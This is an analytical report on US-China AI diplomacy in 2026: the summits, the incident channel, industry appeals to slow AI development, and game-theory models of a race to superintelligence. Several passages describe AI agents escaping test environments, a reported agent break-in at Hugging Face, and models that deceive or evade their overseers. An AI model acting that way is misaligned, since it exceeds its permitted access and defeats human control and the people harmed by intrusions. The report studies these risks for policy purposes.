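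When the same two officials handle tariffs, chips and AI safety, either side can withhold cooperation on safety to win concessions on chips. A purely technical exchange avoids that, but because so little is at stake, it can lapse without much protest, as the Geneva talks did.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that under either arrangement, governments need agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds, balance economic against security interests and authorise the next step. Without them, it argues, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". The Washington summit produced a communication channel.

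### Washington, September 2026

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026 and held talks with Trump at the White House on the 24th. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's readout, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI and "not guard against each other", presumably a complaint about chip restrictions. He also proposed that they continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, and said that AI "must be kept under human control".

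China's account presents Trump as broadly agreeable. According to Sputnik's Chinese-language service, he said that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. The headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described Trump as resisting curbs on the same day. The two accounts are compatible, because a leader can favour talks about AI and still oppose limits on it.

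The two governments published the formal outcomes a day later. The United States issued a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China issued a list, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), where AI is the seventh of eight items. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI, which match almost word for word. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", give a date for the next exchange, and record an agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

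Officials must have negotiated this wording, so it is the best evidence available of what the two governments actually agreed. The remaining differences are small:

- The White House calls the meetings the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China calls them the "AI Dialogue". The channel is likewise for "SI incidents" in one text and "AI incidents" in the other.
- The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and China expected it "in November 2026".
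- China's list omits the agreement on the term "super intelligence" that the White House reported.

Washington uses "SI" to mean all AI, so the Chinese name is an accurate translation and neither text singles out superintelligence.

Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that the two governments counted the September talks between Bessent and He as the first. On 28 September, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). China's list also included an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. The list did not connect the memorandum to AI, although a future crisis could well involve AI systems.

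### What the incident channel leaves undefined

The main purpose of an incident channel is to prevent misunderstandings. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test environment and breaks into a Chinese power company. China would see an attack coming from the United States and might respond accordingly. A prompt message from Washington admitting the accident and giving technical details to help stop the agent could prevent that. A Tsinghua expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China also warned that others could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. She thought a sweeping framework for cooperation was unrealistic, but listed communication about incidents among the narrow areas where the two countries' interests overlap.

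The September texts don't define an incident. Any government worried about loss of control would want to know about a case like the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. But the victim was an American company, and the texts don't make clear whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing. A cyberattack by criminals using a Chinese model is a different case, because the model is following its users' instructions. A third case is a dangerous ability that a laboratory discovers in testing, before it has harmed anyone. A warning about such an ability could be the most useful of all, but the company would also have the strongest commercial reasons to keep it secret.

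The notice each side must give the other is just as vague. The texts set no deadline and don't specify who sends the message, who answers it or what it has to contain. They also don't specify whether the recipient may ask questions, which matters if one government suspects an incident that the other has not reported.

Bessent gave a few more details about the channel on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he said it would let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. That would cover the escaped agent but probably not attacks by unknown hackers. "Serious" and "promptly" still need definitions, and this was one government's description. Press reports have compared the channel to the Cold War "red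 telephone", but a serious AI incident may be harder to recognise than a nuclear missile.

Even with a well-defined channel, a government can only report what it knows. Private companies build and run most frontier models, so an official in Washington can't report an escape that a company has not noticed or has chosen not to disclose. Officials may also hesitate to tell a rival about a weakness at one of their leading laboratories. A warning about an accident reveals something about what the laboratory was working on, and the recipient can't easily tell whether it was really an accident.

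The channel is therefore at level 3 as an agreement, but it may not yet have reached that level as a working line of communication. In November, Bessent was still describing it as something the two countries were establishing, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

### Did the SI Dialogue meet by November?

It is unclear whether the Dialogue held its promised exchange. In the 10 November speech, Bessent said the United States had "begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue". The two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. Xinhua's report on the same speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), said the two countries were "currently establishing" the dialogue. Both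 accounts describe plans and mention no session that had already taken place.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and China's readout does not mention the Dialogue. On 23 November the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, held an online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), about how the two countries were "moving forward" with the Dialogue and the channel. The title suggests that most of this was still to come. These accounts do not mention a confirmed session of the kind Bessent described, with officials comparing how they test models. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments could count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the November exchange.

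Bessent's agenda is the most specific that either government has offered. Testing before release is closely connected to loss of control, because tests are the main way developers find out whether a model deceives or tries to escape its overseers. Exchanging test methods would also be fairly easy to arrange, since neither country would have to slow down or show the other its models. The exchange would remain at level 3 until the two governments promised to carry out particular tests or act on the results.

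### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. This time the two governments did not publish matching texts, and the American account comes mainly from what Trump and Bessent said afterwards.

Trump said the leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses the phrase "minimum guardrails". Neither phrase identifies a limit, and "guardrails" might mean tests before release, a ban on certain uses or just the incident channel by another name.

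Trump also said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and were both strongly interested in it, but had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance. If Trump meant superintelligence in the older sense of AI that far exceeds people, this would be the first known conversation about it between the two leaders. But Trump uses the term for all AI, so the remark may show only that the leaders talked about AI, which is level 1.

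The most substantial claim from the Shenzhen summit came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November, after returning, that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding on military uses of AI. AsiaOne carried Reuters' report of the interview as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent's two descriptions of the understanding don't quite match. He said that people should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

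The first version would cover an armed drone that chooses its own target, and so restrict weapons that interest both countries' forces. The second would permit the same drone if a commander had ordered the operation. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, since a soldier who approves a machine's recommendations every few seconds is involved in each decision without necessarily controlling it. In practice, the understanding would apply mostly to today's targeting and planning software.

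Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which says Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's view, reports no reply from Trump, and does not mention guardrails, superintelligence or military decisions.

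Bessent may have been describing a real understanding that China preferred not to publish. Or Xi may have repeated China's usual line about human control, Trump agreed, and the American side took this as a more definite agreement than the Chinese side did. A public confirmation from Beijing would settle the question.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. In the same interview, Bessent said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that competition with China would not affect the military understanding.

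### The two governments' accounts compared

The table covers only what each side reported about AI. The Washington entries come from the White House fact sheet, China's readout and China's list of outcomes. The Shenzhen entries come from the remarks by Trump and Bessent and the Xinhua readout.

| Summit and point | American account | Chinese account | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington:** regular talks | SI Dialogue; next exchange "by" November | AI Dialogue; next exchange "in" November | 3 |
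| **Washington:** incident channel | Agreed, for SI incidents | Agreed, for AI incidents | 3 |
| **Washington:** the term "super intelligence" | Agreed by both leaders | **No such agreement**; China later said it respected the US choice | 1 |
| **Washington:** human control and preventing misuse | **Absent from the passage on SI** | Xi's position, not a listed outcome | 1 |
| **Shenzhen:** guardrails | Agreed, content unstated | **Absent** | 1; 2 if China confirmed a shared concern |
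| **Shenzhen:** superintelligence | Discussed, without a definition | **Absent** | 1 |
| **Shenzhen:** humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | **Absent** | 4 if China confirmed it |
| **Shenzhen:** AI "under human control" | Close to Bessent's point, but for military use only | Xi's position, for all AI | 1 |

China's silence on the American points after Shenzhen is some reason to doubt Bessent's version, because China has been willing to list AI agreements it accepted, as it did in September with the Dialogue and the channel. But the silence does not prove that Xi rejected those points. Governments also leave things out of readouts because officials are still negotiating, because a point is awkward at home, or because they want to keep it as a concession for later.

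The two sides are closest to agreement on human control of AI. Xi raised it at both summits, and Bessent included "human judgment" in the planned agenda for the Dialogue. But China did not list human control among the outcomes of the Washington summit, although Xi had pressed it there, so even Beijing did not treat the principle as agreed. The principle also leaves open whether human control requires a limit on how capable AI becomes or only a person who can shut it down. A government that believes its own laboratories have their systems under control could endorse it without changing anything.

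Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If both governments then publish the same sentence on military decisions, as they did on nuclear weapons after the Lima meeting, Bessent's understanding will become a political commitment at level 4.

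## What reasons do Washington and Beijing give for refusing limits?

On 14 September 2026, ten days before the Washington summit, Trump and China's foreign ministry separately dismissed the growing alarm about frontier AI. Both governments were responding to a series of appeals from inside the American AI industry. Trump said the United States had to win the race and already had all the safeguards it needed. The Chinese spokesperson called the American debate fear-mongering, and many people in China suspected that a slowdown would lock in an American lead.

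### What the companies and their staff asked for

The largest appeal came from employees. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement released in July, they wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that work. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. The total later passed 1,300, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank.

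The statement does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The employees thought that the world might need "the option to buy time" and that it had no way to do so, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. The headline of ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstates the request, although some signatories did want more. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". IFP has since recommended that, as a modest first step, Washington use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them.

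Amodei went further on 12 September. In June, Anthropic had already suggested a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI, though *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, in Scientific American, found that the company gave few specifics. According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, Amodei still thought in January that a slowdown was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back.

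Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for the change of mind. AI had begun to help build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The other reason was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. The essay proposes three steps:

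1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this immediately, whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because it raises legal problems.
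3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

Training would continue under this plan. "Pacing" means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to domestic legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the follow-up's five principles, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

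Altman told Fortune on 11 September that Trump and Xi would win the Nobel Peace Prize together if they could agree on a deal that "should be easy to agree to". He thought the terms would fit on one page (Ma, 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*). Neither country would risk losing control of AI to beat the other, and both would follow shared rules on development, testing and monitoring before anyone proceeded. Altman also wanted the two countries, or an international body, to make sure that neither broke the rules or pulled far ahead.

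The rules in Altman's deal might fit on a page, but overseeing them would require Chinese and American officials, or inspectors both sides trusted, to look inside each country's most closely guarded laboratories. If the deal were written into a treaty, it would be a binding and verified commitment, which is level 5 on the five-level scale and well above anything the two governments have discussed in public.

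In the same week as these appeals, on 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that many colleagues did believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%.

### The American case: win the race and use the law

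Trump answered on social media on 14 September, writing that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that "Whoever wins AI, wins!" According to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), a Fortune article, Trump also telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage and put the president on speaker. Trump told the audience, "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress." He called fears that AI would take over a "hoax".

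This argument centres on the race. As Hagstrom (2026) summarises it in *China 'respects' Trump's decision to refer to artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*, the United States must not lose to China, and Americans who oppose data centres are helping Beijing. That is a reasonable objection to slowing down alone, but a weaker answer to Amodei and Altman, who wanted both countries to accept limits. Amodei also promised that pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. To reject a joint slowdown, the administration has to argue something more, for example that China would cheat or, as Kratsios argued at the UN, that the agreement would give foreigners authority over American companies.

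Trump also argued that existing law is enough. In mid-September he said the United States already had guardrails for regulating and prosecuting AI companies, according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026), and on the morning of the summit he called the Department of Justice "our guardrail". Prosecutors can deal with much of the harm people do with AI, such as fraud, but they normally act after the harm is done, and they need a person or company that has broken a law.

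An escaped AI agent is a harder case, because convicting its developers would not restore control if people had lost it permanently. On 29 September, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, a reporter asked Trump who should be held accountable when an AI agent commits a crime like hacking. Trump replied, "It's not AI, it's SI," and went on to talk about the new name, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026).

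Trump was speaking after a lunch with AI executives, whose companies had signed an accord. Asked whether it was binding, he said, "I think it's morally binding." Altman later called the accord "much better than nothing" but thought more would be needed (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*). The accord is a promise by companies, so it gives China no assurance about what the American government will do.

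A strong president is an odd safeguard to offer, because it depends on who holds the office. It has some value in an emergency, when a president can act faster than Congress. But Trump's successor may disagree with him, and Beijing could not base its plans on the judgment of one American leader.

On 24 September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is", clearly meaning the rules rather than the technology. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Bloomberg, which took the post to mean that Trump expected no moves on guardrails at the summit.

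By November Trump sounded less certain. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), published two days after the Shenzhen summit, quotes him saying of superintelligence, "It may be too super." That remark and his talk of "joint guardrails" with Xi are the closest he has come to accepting that AI could be too capable, and they are hard to reconcile with his calling such fears a hoax in September.

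Still, Trump attached no policy to the remark and did not say what level of intelligence would be too high. The same week, the White House promoted his Fox News interview from Shenzhen as "a message of American resurgence". The web page carrying the White House's *ICYMI* (2026) lists "Lead the World in SI" first among its top priorities. At the summit itself, Trump still opposed global regulation that might stifle AI.

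### The Chinese case: fear-mongering and a frozen lead

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun also responded on 14 September, calling the current discussion in the United States "fear-mongering" that would only "hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance". His objection has little in common with Trump's, because Trump rejected global governance altogether, while Guo was defending the kind China favours.

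The ministry publicly complained about alarmism, but the Fortune article reports that the Chinese public generally sees the idea of a slowdown as an American attempt to stay ahead. Professor Babic of the University of Hong Kong called Amodei's essay "self-serving editorializing", published just as the gap between Chinese and American models was shrinking. Shengyu Liu, an engineer at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, wrote that Anthropic achieving advanced AI would be like Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Liu wanted frontier AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide that.

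Some Americans shared the suspicion about motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that the commercial race was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself.

The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei did write that a coordinated strategy would preserve the United States' lead. But Anthropic took on the first step of the plan without waiting for China or anyone else to do the same. Puel called the measures modest, but described this as the first time a laboratory had committed itself to measures of this kind without coordination. A proposal can also be right about the danger even if it serves its author's interests.

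Amodei probably had to promise to keep America ahead to get a hearing in Washington, but that promise makes the plan unattractive in Beijing. Calling China one of the "authoritarian governments" with which democracies should "attempt to coordinate" would also have made the plan less appealing there.

### Export controls as an obstacle

China's suspicion stems partly from U.S. restrictions on selling it the most advanced chips. Training frontier AI takes enormous amounts of compute, so from Beijing's point of view, Washington has already imposed a slowdown, and only on China. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Fortune that Xi was unhappy with American efforts to contain Chinese AI, and that China "does not need U.S. permission" to speed up or slow down.

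Amodei supports the controls. Within days of publishing the essay, he repeated that the United States should not sell advanced chips to China, while asking both countries to agree on a "speed limit". Combining the two makes some sense, because a country with a comfortable lead can take more time over safety. But China would be accepting a limit on its progress while remaining cut off from the hardware it needs to catch up. It would almost certainly ask for chips in return, and chips are the concession many in Washington least want to make.

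American policy has also been inconsistent. In December 2025 Trump announced that the government would license exports of Nvidia's H200 and other advanced chips. Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended it, arguing that progress in AI had plateaued, so strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and might achieve little. The UN scientific panel's findings on the rapid progress of AI agents contradict the claim that progress had plateaued.

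The restrictions have since tightened again. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Further chip restrictions followed in November. Washington is therefore willing to restrict frontier AI when it sees a threat to national security, but it has refused to limit how capable American systems may become.

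The CFR article also mentions reports that Anthropic engineers were working with the US National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. A Chinese official who read that would have trouble seeing the company's safety proposals as neutral.

Because of these disputes, export controls give China a grievance to raise whenever Americans propose restraint, and they tie any safety agreement to a commercial and military dispute that is much older and harder to settle. Removing the controls would not be enough to produce an agreement, because China would still have its own reasons for wanting to lead in AI.

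### What "always under human control" commits China to

When China speaks in favor of limits, it most often says that AI must remain under human control. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that China and the United States had "both the capability and responsibility" to ensure that AI development is "always under human control", according to The Business Times.

As worded, this commits China to very little. Xi stated an aim but named no action that China would take or give up to achieve it. The sentence sets no maximum capability, requires no test before release, and doesn't oblige a laboratory to stop if its researchers find that they can't control a model. Xi also didn't offer to let anyone else check. Under the five-level scale, the sentence is a statement of concern by one leader, and it would rise to level 2 if both governments put their names to it.

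The American employees and Amodei want extra time because they doubt that developers can control the systems they may soon build, whereas Xi said that the two countries already have the "capability" to do so.

The phrase can also be read more strictly. If AI must *always* be under human control, no one may build a superintelligence until they know how to control it. That would be a serious condition, close to Altman's proposal that neither country should take a loss-of-control risk. But China has not said that it reads the phrase this way.

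It is also unclear which humans Xi meant. In the same month Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, called for more government oversight of AI because it directly threatened the Communist Party's control, according to a New York Times report cited by Fortune. Chinese officials may therefore see stopping chatbots from spreading forbidden opinions and making companies obey the state as part of keeping AI under human control. A government could do both thoroughly and still build an AI system that it could not shut down.

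### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion", I. J. Good's old term for machines designing ever better machines. jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", but the warning about survival doesn't depend on the translation.

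This is essentially the fear that the foreign ministry had dismissed two months earlier. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The Party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to its own officials, so the editors were unlikely to print such a passage carelessly. The essay also appeared just before a meeting where AI was bound to come up.

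There are good reasons to doubt that the essay marks a change of policy. jacquesthibs points out that some readers may see it as the journal's own view, and it does not call for slowing down. Chinese laboratories are also not behaving as though the government had told them to be careful about self-improving AI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are starting to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, which would explain why such plans worry them less.

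Xi's own words are the best evidence of whether the essay reflects policy. In the Chinese readout from Shenzhen, published three days after the essay, Xi repeated the usual phrase about human control and did not mention an intelligence explosion or human survival. The essay probably makes it safer for Chinese officials and researchers to discuss loss of control openly. Its language would count as policy if it appeared in a speech by Xi or in rules for Chinese laboratories.

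The foreign ministry and *Qiushi* may also disagree less than they appear to. Guo was answering Americans whose proposals would restrict China, while the essay was about the governance that China itself promotes. Beijing could believe that AI is dangerous and still reject a solution designed by its rival.

### Is leaving AI alone "China's position also"?

In his post of 24 September, Trump said he wanted to leave SI exactly where it was and added, "That is China's position also." He posted this before the day's talks, so he cannot have been reporting what Xi said in them. China's readout contains no similar statement. The Business Times contrasted Trump's opposition to guardrails with Xi's remarks later that day, which it read as showing some openness to setting boundaries.

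Whether Trump was right depends on which part of AI policy he meant:

| Issue | Trump administration | China | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slowdown of frontier AI | Rejects it | Dismisses the alarm behind it; has not proposed one | Mostly |
| Domestic rules | Existing law is enough | The security minister wants more oversight | No |
| International rules | Rejects global governance | Favours them, through the UN and its own new organisation | No |
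| Chip export controls | Tightened again in November | Objects to them | No |
| Talks between the two countries | Accepts them | Accepts them | Yes |

Trump's claim is wrong about Chinese policy in general. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the advisory firm DGA, said before the summit that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety". China is also unhappy with the current arrangement on chips, so it presumably wants some things to change.

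Trump was more accurate about superintelligence itself, though, because neither government has offered a slowdown, the item in the table that would most directly affect whether anyone builds it. Triolo thought any agreement was "a long way" off because the two sides had not even settled which models to test, how to test them, or what role governments should play.

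## Why is a binding agreement hard even if both sides fear the same outcome?

Even if Trump and Xi both sincerely believed that a race to superintelligence could end in disaster for their own countries, they might still race, because each would worry that the other was continuing in secret. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) called out-of-control AI a threat to both countries, but thought substantial cooperation unlikely soon because both treat AI as a key field of economic and military competition. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do, helps show which obstacles would remain even if both governments feared the same disaster.

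### A race between two states

Suppose two states must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back on superintelligence or race for it. If both hold back, each gets 3 points, on an arbitrary scale of how good the outcome is for that state. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1, because they spend heavily and neither gains a lead.

Now suppose the states also share a danger. If any state races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that takes 20 points from each state. This lowers each state's expected payoff by 20p in every outcome except mutual restraint.

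| What the two states do | Payoff to state A | If p = 2% | If p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A races alone | 4 − 20p | 3.6 | 2 |
| A holds back and B races | 0 − 20p | −0.4 | −2 |
| Both race | 1 − 20p | 0.6 | −1 |

If p is 2%, A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 3.6 rather than 3 if B holds back, and 0.6 rather than −0.4 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 0.6, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The familiar argument that "if we don't build it, they will" has this structure. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* sets out that argument in order to dispute it.

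If p is 10%, racing alone is worth only 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so a state that expects its rival to hold back wants to hold back too. Mutual restraint is now stable, but so is mutual racing, because a state whose rival is racing gets −1 by joining in and −2 by staying out. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone stays at their post, while any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. The game becomes a stag hunt once p rises above 5%, the point where racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth 3.

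In a stag hunt, holding back requires trust. Racing earns a state one extra point whatever its rival does, while holding back avoids the catastrophe only if the rival also holds back. Restraint is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the rival will hold back is at least 5% divided by p. That chance has to be at least 25% when p is 20%, 50% when p is 10%, and almost 100% when p is just above 5%. The more a state fears catastrophe, the less trust it needs, but in this game it always needs some.

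Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it belongs to this second type, which they call a trust dilemma. Whether they are right depends on quantities nobody can measure well. The turning point is the extra value of racing alone divided by the loss from the catastrophe, here 1/20, or 5%. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, the turning point would rise to 35%. A government that believes "whoever wins AI, wins" could accept that the danger is considerable and still find it rational to race.

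Two governments that disagree about p also disagree about which game they are in. Suppose Washington puts the risk at 2% and Beijing puts it at 10% (the roles could be reversed). Beijing would gladly hold back if Washington did, but it can see that Washington prefers to race whatever Beijing does. Holding back alone would give Beijing −2 and racing would give it −1, so it joins a race that it expects to go badly. Even estimates as close as 4% and 6% would have the same effect.

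Bessent's plan for the two countries to compare how they test advanced models therefore has some practical importance. Shared evidence about how often models deceive or escape could bring the two estimates closer, even if neither government promised anything.

### What the published models add

Researchers have published several formal models of the race since 2025. Many concern AGI rather than superintelligence, but they assume the winner gains a similarly large advantage.

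*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) contains the model closest to the game above. Each of two countries chooses either a normal pace or a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will reach AGI first, and if either chooses the faster pace, both lose the same number of points. Suppose that speeding up alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, and that first place is worth 10 points more than second. The expected gain from speeding up, before subtracting the shared loss, is then 2 points. If the shared loss is below 2 points, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 2, mutual caution becomes stable. The model assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards, which Abraham and colleagues list among its limitations.

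*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that a larger shared catastrophe does nothing to slow a race already under way. In the table, once B is racing, A loses 20p whether or not it joins in, so the danger cancels out of A's decision and only the one-point gain from racing remains. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". A greater danger even widens the range of conditions in which rational states deploy AI at an expected loss.

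In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries choose before the race starts, while Tan's model assumes that the rival is already accelerating. The United States and China are closer to the situation in Tan's model, and they would have to slow down more or less together to reach mutual restraint.

Tan also predicts that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", will not stop the race. Events in 2026 fit this prediction so far. The break-in at Hugging Face helped change Amodei's mind but did not lead either government to slow down. This is weak evidence, because the break-in did little lasting harm.

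One remedy in Tan's model is to share the prize. In the table, if the winner shared enough to raise the loser's payoff from 0 to more than 1, the loser would have no reason to join the race. But the winner would have to keep its promise to share after gaining the power to break it.

The danger also cancels out only if one state's restraint does nothing to reduce it. If a second racer made catastrophe more likely, for example by forcing the first to cut corners, the danger would no longer cancel out completely. In the game above, a state should hold back even against a racing rival if joining the race would add more than five percentage points to p.

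Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for this. In their model the outcome depends on how the winner behaved, so a state that pauses still has some chance of winning safely, while a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. With two evenly matched states, a prize that goes entirely to the winner and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give roughly these results:

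- If the catastrophe costs less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both states race.
- If it costs between 1.6 and 8.9 times as much, both racing and pausing are stable, and the outcome depends on trust.
- If it costs more than 8.9 times as much, each state should pause even if the other races.

Anyone who thinks that losing control could mean extinction would probably put the harm well above the last figure. A state that is ahead also has less to gain from racing, because it will probably win anyway. If a state has a 73% chance of winning when both sides behave alike, it should match a rival's pause once a catastrophe would be about 0.4 times as bad as a safe win would be good. The rival should match a pause only once that ratio reaches about 2.8. This is awkward for Washington, which says it is ahead but rejects a slowdown.

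Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than people commonly assume, because concern about losing control is rising. Their evidence is expert statements, opinion polls and government action up to 2024. Governments have been less encouraging since then, and the summit declarations of 2025 and 2026 dropped the subject. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe, although this doesn't affect the mathematics.

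### Repetition and detection

Governments make this choice more than once. If they expect to face each other again, the threat of retaliation can sustain restraint even when p alone is too low to do so.

Suppose the two states play the 2% game round after round. They agree to hold back, and if either catches the other cheating, both race from then on. A state that cheats gets 3.6 instead of 3 until its rival notices, and only 0.6 afterwards. Let d be the weight that a government places on the next round compared with this one, and let k be the number of rounds for which cheating goes unseen. Restraint then holds if

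d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

where T is the payoff for racing alone, R for mutual restraint and P for mutual racing. Here the right-hand side is 0.6 divided by 3, or 0.2. If d is 0.8, d^k is about 0.21 after seven rounds and 0.17 after eight, so the agreement survives if inspectors need up to seven rounds to find a violation. A less patient government, with d at 0.5, would cheat unless they needed no more than two. If each round lasted three months, inspectors would have 21 months in the first case and six in the second.

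This is fairly encouraging, because inspection doesn't have to be perfect or immediate. But the formula assumes that retaliation still works when it comes, and a short lead in superintelligence might be decisive. Suppose three rounds of secret racing give a state a permanent advantage, while its rival needs four to notice. The cheating state then keeps its 3.6 for ever instead of falling back to 0.6. Since 3.6 is more than 3, no amount of patience will protect the agreement. Inspectors would have to find a violation before the lead became decisive, and nobody knows how long that would take.

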